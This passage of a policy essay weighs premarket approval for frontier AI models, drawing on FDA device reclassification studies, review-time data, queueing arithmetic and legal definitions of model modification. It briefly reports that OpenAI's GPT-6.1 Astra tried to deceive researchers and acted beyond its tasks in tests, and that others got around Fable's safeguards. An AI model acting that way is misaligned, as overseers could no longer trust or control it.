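| Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and submissions of new devices by about 315% relative to matched types. A typical device type went from attracting one entirely new firm every 14 years to one every two years. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced, so strict review had evidently been keeping newcomers out.

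Rogers describes the accompanying rise in serious adverse events as statistically insignificant. That is true of the combined measure, but hospitalisations rose significantly relative to the preferred controls, from one every four years to about three a year. The other two comparisons show almost the same increase, with wider margins of error. Rogers's slides for a 2023 conference used the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety", which seems fairer than the later paper's conclusion that safety did not systematically change.

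Some of the increase probably reflects greater use, since submissions roughly quadrupled. The study can't separate use from risk because only three of the 12 device types match identifiable procedures in the insurance data. The paper roughly estimates the cost of extra deaths at $10.8 million a year per device type and the benefit from new patents at $32 million. The confidence intervals run as high as $24 million for the cost and as low as $20.5 million for the benefit, so a net loss is possible.

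Moving devices from Class II to Class I lowered the prices of outpatient procedures that use them. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but the estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. This estimate uses 15 device types that a language model matched to procedures. When professional medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%.

Serious adverse events declined too. The paper estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71% below the level predicted from the controls, and inventors became about twice as likely to emphasise safety in their patents. If these findings are right, the FDA's review had been making these products less safe.

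### An injury database that was still growing

The estimate of 1.77 fewer hospitalisations a year cannot be an absolute decline, because a device type averages only 0.14 a year. The estimate is possible only because reports for the control devices rose steeply after the rule change.

Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, offered an explanation in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discussed an earlier version of the study at the FTC's *Sixteenth Annual Microeconomics Conference* (2023). The FDA's adverse-event database began taking reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened just as the database began taking manufacturers' reports.

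Suppose a reclassified type causes 10 hospitalisations a year and its control causes 20, both before and after the change. If the database captures a tenth of them at first and all of them later, reports rise from 1 to 10 for the reclassified type and from 2 to 20 for the control. The method then shows a fall of 9 a year, although safety has not changed. Fiedler adds that parallel trends in the early years are less reassuring than they look, because the early counts were so low.

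Rogers responds with several checks in the 2025 version. The best one leaves out manufacturers' reports, as Fiedler had suggested, and serious events still fall in the remaining reports, most of whose sources had been in the database since 1993. Estimating proportional changes also helps, because reports in both groups in the example above rise tenfold and the false effect disappears. Hospitalisations are still 69 to 79% lower in the paper's proportional model, though this estimate would be misleading if the wider coverage raised reports by different proportions in the two groups.

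The other checks are weaker. Reclassified types had about half as many recalls as their controls in the long run, but the recall data begin in 2000, so it is unclear whether the groups had similar rates before the change. The FDA also moved more than 200 other types to Class I in 2015, and neither serious injuries nor recalls changed detectably. This suggests that manufacturers don't stop reporting injuries when their products enter Class I, but it can't rule out an effect of the database's 1996 expansion, which ended long before 2015.

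Rogers accepts that the expansion probably enlarged the initial decline. The database is also a poor measure of how common injuries are because many go unreported, as *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* points out. There is fairly good evidence that dropping review did little harm to the safety of these low-risk products, but it is much less certain that it made them safer.

Fiedler also doubted that the results apply to other devices, because the Class III types that the FDA downgraded look very different from those it kept in Class III. For the moves to Class I, Fiedler questioned why the FDA had classified the matched controls differently if they were really so similar. Rogers likewise limits the findings to lower-risk types within each class.

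### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

If less review did lead to fewer injuries, manufacturers must have had a reason to take more care. Rogers proposes that they feared lawsuits. In the early 1990s, courts often held that FDA clearance of a Class II device barred injured patients from suing under state law. Class I devices have no such clearance, so their manufacturers lost that defence.

In the paper's model, a manufacturer spends on safety until another dollar saves less than a dollar in expected damages and financing costs. A strong legal defence leaves few damages to avoid, so the manufacturer does only what the regulator requires. Without the defence it may do more, but only if it could pay the damages. A manufacturer with assets u that causes harm L pays the smaller of the two and goes bankrupt if L is larger. Its expected damages are therefore the average of min(L, u), which can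 be far below the average harm.

Two findings fit this explanation. Larger firms, which have more to lose, increased their safety-related patents most and had the largest falls in serious events. The 2015 reclassifications, which did not improve safety, mostly covered devices for which patients could already sue the manufacturer.

In 1996, however, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the same defence for devices that stayed in Class II. Control devices in Class II therefore lost much of their protection at about the same time as the reclassified ones, and the types that moved in 1998 had lost much of it two years earlier. The difference in liability between the groups may have been too small or too brief to explain a large difference in injuries. Larger firms might also have improved more simply because they had bigger research budgets.

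Liability could discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones, but the Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* summarises research on medical devices that found no slowdown in firms' patenting because of litigation.

### Old products and new ones

The other proposed mechanism is that review adds less once people know how a type of product fails. Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and asked whether older types fared better after reclassification. To allow for differences in use, Rogers measured safety by the share of adverse-event reports that involved serious harm.

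For device types moved from Class III to Class II, the estimated effect on safety is harmful for types younger than about 30 years and beneficial for older ones. The estimates imply that reclassifying a type at age 10 would raise its share of serious reports by about 10 percentage points. Relaxing review early can therefore raise risk, even though patenting increases most for young products.

For moves from Class II to I, the turning point is about 63 years. That is twice as long as for Class III, which seems strange because Class II products are safer. Both numbers are less certain than the general pattern. The fitted line for Class II is so flat that shifting it by 0.3 percentage points would move the turning point by ten years, and the estimate for Class III rests on just 25 types, including some that companies had asked the FDA to reclassify.

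For new high-risk products, the best evidence is about coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the US and European markets from 2004 to 2013. European rules required evidence of safety and performance, which private certifiers checked. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial. Doctors could choose among 39 stents on average in Europe and 11 in the US, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. A stent's trials had typically enrolled 1,313 patients by the time it entered the US, compared with 280 when a stent entered Europe.

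Some stents on sale in Europe were in American trials at the time and others were not, so Grennan and Town could test whether doctors learned from the trials. As results came in, European doctors' use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier. Their use of the other stents showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors learned from the American trials but learned almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

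They then built a model of the market to weigh better information against delay, higher costs and fewer products. The total benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials were 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Longer trials could have raised the total benefit in Europe by roughly 4 to 6%, not counting what Europe learned from American trials.

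The optimal amount of testing depended heavily on how uncertain quality was and how informative trials were. With half as much uncertainty, or trials only a fifth as informative, there was almost no case for testing beyond the European requirement. Better follow-up after launch could also replace trials. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would have been to add no further trials, and the total benefit would have risen by up to 18%.

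Both regions already tested stents for safety, so this study addresses how much effectiveness testing to require. It also takes the set of inventions as given, so it misses any stents that companies never developed because trials were too expensive. Rogers's results on patents suggest that such losses can be large. Even so, the two studies fit together reasonably well, and they suggest that premarket evidence is worth most for products whose quality is still in doubt and least for familiar ones.

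### Do frontier models meet the conditions for lighter review?

**Known failure modes.** General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use only since 2022, so by age alone they are decades short of either turning point. Age is a crude measure, since a popular model can get more use in a week than many medical devices get in years. But experience with one model helps only if the next one fails in similar ways. Contact lenses did not gain new abilities, whereas Mythos had hacking skills that years of experience with weaker models could not have tested. Lighter review is easier to defend for a model that can do only what its well-studied predecessors could.

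This doesn't automatically justify a long review of every new model. In the stent study, uncertainty favoured testing only when the tests were informative. If a regulator's tests can't reveal the failures that matter, another three months of testing would mostly cause delay.

Moving medical devices to Class I may have increased manufacturers' liability, because clearance had given them a legal defence. Frontier AI developers need no federal approval, so they have no such defence to lose. A new generic standard could reduce their liability if the law protected developers who met it from lawsuits. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

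A right to sue may still achieve little if victims can't prove what happened. A surgeon can remove a broken implant and read the manufacturer's name on it, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. The developer can also argue that the attacker alone was to blame.

Suppose Larch, a developer with $2 billion in assets, deploys Heron, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but Larch's expected damages are only $2 million because it can't pay more than it has. A safeguard that costs $10 million and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save Larch only $1 million, so liability doesn't give Larch enough reason to buy it. A developer with $60 billion in assets would save $30 million and should buy it.

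Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to demand precautions. In this example, adding a $5 billion policy to Larch's own assets would raise the combined saving to $3.5 million, still well below the safeguard's price. Liability can therefore do more to prevent ordinary harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, than to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

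Lighter review before release relies on someone being able to notice and fix problems afterwards. This is easier with a model on the developer's own servers than with an implanted device such as a stent, because the developer can keep records of use, search them for misuse and change or withdraw the model within hours. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this advantage. Records also help most with harms that happen often enough to leave a pattern, and they may give no clear warning of a single catastrophic attack.

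## Can individual review keep pace with model releases?

Frontier models are a new kind of product, so it may be worth waiting for evidence about them before release. But developers release these models very often, so by the time a long review clears a model, its developer may be about to replace it.

### A year of releases

The table lists notable releases in 2026. It leaves out smaller models, and after April it is only a selection.

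| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | New top general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | No, specialised for programming |
| February 5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Mid-February | Z.ai | GLM-5 (open weights) | No |
| Mid-February | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (open weights) | No |
| February 17 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No |
| February 19 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
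| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Mythos, for selected partners | Yes |
| April 16 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| April 24 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 (open weights) | No |
| June 26 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, for selected partners | Yes |
| Early September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Probably not |

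A regulator that had to review every model in the table would have received 11 between February and April, a rate of 44 a year. If it reviewed only new top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it would have received five, or 20 a year. Three months is a short sample, so both rates are rough.

The narrow definition excludes some models that a regulator might well want to review. One is GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, a skill close to hacking. Others are open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones but which nobody can withdraw after release.

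OpenAI launched three models in September and planned to launch a fourth, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck". On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, Astra had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

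A developer's own testing can therefore stop a major release. But OpenAI set its own standard, and a competitor with a lower one could have launched a similar model. The case also complicates the count of reviews, because if OpenAI had applied for approval before it finished testing, officials would have spent time reviewing a model that never went on sale.

### How long the FDA takes

The best current figures on review times are for medical devices. The table uses the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and covers submissions from fiscal year 2024, because the agency has decided nearly all of them. De Novo is the route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate.

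| Route | Average days with the FDA | Average days with the manufacturer | Average total | FDA's target | Share on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 75 | 69 | 144 | 90 FDA days | 99% |
| De Novo | 121 | 126 | 248 | 150 FDA days | 99% |
| PMA, without an advisory panel | 171 | 149 | 320 | 180 FDA days | 97% |

The FDA's clock stops while the agency waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or supply more data, and these pauses make up about half of the total time. The FDA can therefore meet nearly all its targets while a premarket approval (PMA) takes more than ten months. An AI review with a 30-day limit could also take longer than 30 days if the clock stopped whenever officials asked Larch for another test.

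Sudden demand also lengthens reviews. De Novo applications from fiscal year 2019 took an average of 213 days. The average rose to 369 days for applications from 2021, when the FDA was also handling a surge in emergency requests for Covid tests and other products. By 2024 it had fallen to about 240 days, measured at the same share of completed cases.

Manufacturers pay user fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and in return the agency accepts goals for review speed. Congress introduced fees for drugs in 1992, and the typical approval time for new drugs fell by roughly half over the following decade. Fees would be easier to collect from frontier developers, which have far more money than most device firms, but they would help only if the regulator could find qualified people to hire.

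The FDA has lost thousands of workers since early 2025. The health department said its largest round of cuts would spare product reviewers, and the effect on review times so far seems small. The FDA spent an average of 76 days on 510(k) submissions from fiscal year 2025, one more than the year before. The average for De Novo requests rose from 248 to 278 days, but it will change because a fifth of the cases are still open. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reports that median drug review times in 2025 still matched the agency's goals.

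MedTech Dive reports that devices approved through PMA in the first half of 2026 had waited an average of 599 days, up from 402 a year earlier, while the average for 510(k) clearances rose by about a week to 156 days. These averages count devices by decision date, so they include old cases the FDA has only just finished. The agency approved 23 devices through PMA in those six months, ten more than in the same period of 2025, and a few outliers raised the PMA average. Some of the increase may therefore come from the FDA clearing its backlog.

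A draft agreement on fees for 2028 to 2032 keeps the PMA goal at 285 days and lowers the 510(k) goal from 128 days to 112, MedTech Dive reports. It also drops the current agreement's hiring targets, according to *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*. Without more staff or quicker ways to work, the shorter 510(k) goal would leave reviewers less time for each device.

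The FDA handles thousands of medical device submissions a year. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 clearances through 510(k) in 2025. The agency could manage that many partly because it was comparing familiar products with similar devices already on the market. Emergo counted only 41 original premarket approvals (PMAs), the closest equivalent to a full review of a new frontier model, and 2,210 supplements to existing PMAs. Updates to existing models could take up most of an AI regulator's time too.

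Firms bear costs beyond the fees. Rogers cites a 2010 survey led by Josh Makower, a medical device entrepreneur, in which companies put their FDA-related spending at an average of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device. They also blamed the 510(k) process for an average delay of ten months. Most of the 204 firms were at an early stage, and the costs were their own estimates. Companies with complaints about the FDA may also have been more likely to respond. Some of the money paid for trials that a careful firm would have run anyway.

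For a frontier developer, the delay would probably cost more than the paperwork. If Heron earned Larch $50 million a month, a five-month review would cost Larch up to $250 million in lost sales, over three times the survey's figure for a PMA.

### Why a nearly full queue becomes a long one

Suppose a review office can handle 12 models a year. If developers submit 10, it might seem that nobody should wait long. But submissions arrive irregularly, and the office can't save the hours it loses in a quiet month for use in a busy one. The simplest model of a queue gives the mean time from submission to decision as

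mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 10 submissions a year, the mean time from submission to decision is 1/(12 − 10), or half a year, and with 11 it rises to 1/(12 − 11), or a full year. The review itself takes a month on average, so with 11 submissions a year, a model waits an average of eleven months before its review begins.

The formula follows from two relationships. In this queueing model, the average number of AI models waiting or under review is arrivals/(capacity − arrivals). With 10 arrivals and capacity for 12 reviews a year, that is 10/2, or five. This average also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each AI model spends waiting or under review, so the mean time is 5/10, or half a year.

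All this assumes that

- models arrive at random, at a steady average rate;
- review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones;
- one team takes the models in order and finishes each before starting the next;
- no developer withdraws a model;
- the queue has run long enough to settle into its average.

Real releases would break most of these assumptions. Competitors often launch close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on February 5, which makes waits longer. More uniform reviews would shorten them. If every review took exactly one month, the mean time would be 3.5 months with 10 arrivals a year and 6.5 months with 11. Developers would also withdraw outdated models, and an office could review the most urgent cases first.

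The last assumption is the least realistic. An office that opened with no backlog and received 11 models a year would take many years to reach the twelve-month average, and by then both the models and the office would have changed. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the risk of running close to full capacity than for forecasting.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing, and subtracting capacity from arrivals gives a better estimate of the backlog. With the narrow count of 20 models a year and capacity for 12, eight models would be waiting after the first year, and a new submission would wait about eight months for its review to begin. With the broad count of 44, the backlog would be 32 models and the wait would be about 32 months.

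Short waits need spare capacity. If developers submitted 20 models a year, the office would need capacity for 32 reviews a year to keep the mean time from submission to decision to one month. Its staff would then have no model to review for more than a third of the time. They could use that time to develop new tests, but a legislature looking for savings might consider them idle.

### How far the frontier moves during a review

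One way to judge how much a review delay matters is to measure how much other models improve in the meantime. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

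At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) during a review lasting m months. The last column uses METR (2026)'s older estimate that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Length of review | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the access window in Order 14409 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 144 days, the average for 510(k) | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
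| 240 days, the SEC's limit for exchange listings | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 320 days, the average for PMA | 7.6-fold | 2.8-fold |

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that inflates every horizon by the same proportion would not affect the growth factors in the table, but one that grows with task length would. Long tasks are also the hardest to measure. METR said in January 2026 that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

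A 4.6-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 4.6 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

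Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compares forecasts based on them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. If that is right, a company that waits eight months for a model loses less than the table suggests. The benchmark rate may still be a better guide to hacking, where an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked and try again.

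If every developer faced the same 240-day review, users would always have models from about eight months earlier, but those models would improve as fast as before. The delay would give hospitals and banks eight months to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, provided somebody told them what the model could do. The delay would also leave developers with far stronger models in-house than anyone outside could use. If only some countries required a review, users elsewhere would get new models first.

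### What deadlines do to decisions

A legal deadline limits delay, but it also changes how officials decide. Much of the evidence comes from drug approvals. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though the 95% confidence interval is very wide (1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning label.

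The FDA disputed the data, arguing that errors had produced much of the difference. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They suspected that deadlines cut short the final discussions about risk.

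Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times cause more serious side effects. A drug's difficulty has little to do with these dates, so officials wanting to finish pending reviews are a likelier cause than difficult drugs taking longer to review and so reaching the deadline more often.

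Device reviewers also work close to their deadlines. More than half of the FDA's premarket approval (PMA) decisions for fiscal year 2024 came between day 175 and day 180 of a 180-day target. The timing alone doesn't show that the decisions were worse, since people often use all the time they have.

A strict deadline for AI reviews could replace delays with false approvals, especially if models went on sale automatically when time ran out. Reviewers could avoid this by refusing every unfinished case, but then developers would have to start again.

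### Who would do the testing

The 12 reviews a year in the queue example are close to what an experienced public body has managed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 models in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is roughly 15 a year, below even the narrow count for 2026. The institute could also choose which models and risks to study and did not have to defend a formal decision about each model, so the same staff would probably complete fewer full reviews.

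In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. The British government had given its own team an initial £100 million. A US approval system of the kind the MONITOR Act proposes would need far more people, which is one reason to have private verifiers do much of the work.

Testing time can also shrink under competition. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A 30-day review would miss such capabilities unless today's tests find them much faster.

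The events of June 2026 show that a check before release can fail to settle whether a model is safe to deploy. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that government officials had helped test its model, Fable, and assured the company that it was safe. The government then imposed export controls after another private company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable returned in July with stricter safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often.

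### Starting before the model is finished

Supporters of individual review can reply that it could start before training ends. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and could let officials test them while training continues. Review would then delay a launch only by the time needed to finish it once the model was ready.

Suppose Larch's model Heron needs a four-month review, and Larch admits the reviewers three months before training ends. The reviewers inspect Larch's security, build tests for Heron's likely uses and measure a checkpoint's hacking ability. When Heron is finished, they repeat the main tests and spend the remaining time attacking its safeguards. Larch launches Heron one month after training ends instead of four.

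This should remove a good deal of the delay, but some work can't be done earlier. The last stages of training can change how a model behaves, and red teams can't test safeguards that Larch hasn't built yet. If a late checkpoint is much better at biology than earlier ones, the reviewers may have to repeat most of their work.

Early testing also doesn't increase the office's capacity. Reviewing Heron early takes just as many staff hours, and if a developer later abandons a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the office spends hours on a review that turns out to be unnecessary. With 10 submissions a year and capacity for 12, a developer that joined the queue four months early would still wait an average of two months after training. If there were 20 submissions a year, the growing backlog would cancel out the four-month head start within the first half-year.

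Reviewers who work inside a company also see secrets that they can't publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. A government reviewer could decide on the full evidence, but rival developers and the public would have little way to check whether it had treated all developers alike.

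## When does an updated model need a new approval?

Even a review that starts early examines Heron as it is on a particular day. Larch will keep changing the product afterwards, often without giving it a new version number, so an approval rule has to specify which changes require a new approval. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm a regulator that can barely handle new models, but with no further reviews, the approval would soon describe a version that is no longer sold.

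### What can change

After approval, Larch can

- train Heron further, which changes its weights;
- rewrite the system instructions, the text that Heron receives before each conversation;
- connect new tools, such as a web browser or access to a customer's email;
- tighten or loosen safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests for dangerous content;
- raise the reasoning budget, the amount of computation Heron may spend before it answers;
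- admit new customers, let them fine-tune the model, or publish the weights.

An update can do harm without changing a model's weights. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI traced them to instructions added in an update and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Changes to the weights can also pass almost unnoticed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without renaming it. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its routine pre-launch tests had not measured flattery.

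Drug regulators have an easier task. Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable regulated unit among the conditions for approval regulation, and for a drug that unit is the molecule. They add that the law partly creates the unit, through categories such as "new molecular entity". An AI law would have to create similar categories for a product with far more components that can change.

### One model, two products

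Whether a release needs a new approval can depend on whether approval covers the underlying model or the model with a particular set of safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are an example. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the first version, Mythos Preview, from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. Two months later it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted.

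If a regulator had approved the weights, its approval would have covered both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone. If it had approved Fable's exact launch configuration, Anthropic would have needed a new approval for the stricter safeguards it added in July, even though it added them to address the government's complaint.

Customers can't easily tell which part of an AI system has changed. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable had become less intelligent, but an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were unchanged and a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own figures for version 5.1 show Fable scoring 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

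Tightening a safeguard isn't always a pure gain in safety. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A successful attack on the fallback probably does less damage because that model is weaker, but a review that excluded it would have missed all of these attacks.

Access to Mythos has also widened. By November, any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for it through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Wider access raises the chance that a customer misuses the model or loses control of an account, even if the software is identical.

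A regulator could deal with this by keeping two records. A capability record would state what the weights can do without safeguards, and a deployment record would cover a particular deployment, including its safeguards, fallback model and customers. Fable and Mythos would share a capability record but have separate deployment records. The regulator would reopen both records for new weights, but only the deployment record for a new safeguard or group of customers. The capability record would also have to state the tools and reasoning budget used in the tests, since adding tools or raising the budget can make the same weights more capable.

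### What the law counts as a modification

Existing laws mostly require a new report, rather than a new approval, when a model is modified. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are new features, new fine-tuning access and the release of weights. These examples closely resemble a list in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

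The definition is partly circular because it counts a change as substantial if the change calls for a new risk assessment, which is what Larch is trying to determine. The bill leaves the missing criteria to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write them. Until then, Larch would rely on the process in its own safety framework.

Retraining fits the definition poorly because it changes the model Larch deploys rather than how Larch deploys it. Larch would have to treat the result as a "new" model, and the bill does not define "new." A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball instead makes anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the resulting model. That rule covers retraining, but it would not by itself cover the sale of Mythos to the general public.

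According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, all frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The July text would also require the largest developers to get a report from an independent verification organization (IVO) at least every six months, whether or not anyone has spotted a modification. This report would cover their framework and safeguards as a whole, so it could reveal many small changes at once.

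California's SB 53 requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model but does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar trigger, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the federal draft from June closely tracked the state laws. The July bill would have displaced state rules on these subjects. The revised bill would not override stronger state rules, so a developer might have to apply both a federal and a Californian test to the same update.

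The EU treats a developer's own updates differently from other companies' modifications. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run is part of the same model's life cycle. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

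Suppose Larch trained Heron with 9 × 10^25 operations and then published its weights. A company that modified Heron would reach the threshold if it used 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that removed Heron's refusals with 10^22 operations would use only 1/3,000 of that amount, though its version might be far more dangerous. The Commission can check fairly easily how much compute a modification used, but compute is a poor measure of how much the modification raises risk.

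| Law | What triggers a new duty | Who judges first | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | New model, or significant change in deployment that requires a risk assessment | Developer, under federal criteria | Public report at or before launch |
| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer | Public report at or before launch |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Developer | Similar to California's |
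| EU, original developer | Material change that undermines the earlier risk assessment, for signatories of the code of practice | Developer | Updated report to the AI Office |
| EU, another company | Modification with more than a third of the original computation | The modifying company | Duties of a provider, for the modification |

### Borrowing an earlier model's tests

Developers already decide which releases need thorough testing, often by comparing the new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, requires the company to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public.

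Sonnet 5 did not meet that description. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests because the model "does not push the capability frontier". It did no expert red teaming and ran no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This was sensible because Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability, and Anthropic would probably have learned little from another expensive trial.

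Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, was a closer case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area, and concluded that Opus 5 posed no greater risk. The company also rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had received the same rating in June.

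This works much like a predicate. An earlier model passes a fuller assessment, and a later one needs less evidence because it seems no more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. But Mythos 5 had been out for only 45 days when Opus 5 was released, which left little time for faults in Mythos 5 to appear.

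Anthropic's trigger guards against predicate creep better than a comparison with the latest model would. The point of comparison moves only when the company publishes a risk analysis, so small changes made between analyses count together toward the trigger. This protection weakens if a brief assessment based on automated tests counts as an analysis, because each model can then qualify for a light review by comparison with the last model that had one.

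The EU's code of practice also lets a developer do less for a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The first condition prevents a model that received a lighter review from serving as the reference for the next one. The second resembles Congress's 1976 decision to let medical devices already on sale serve as predicates.

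In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, and explained that the model was not at the frontier. Critics pointed out that it was better at programming than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, because a model can be weaker overall than a company's best model and still outperform every earlier one at an important task.

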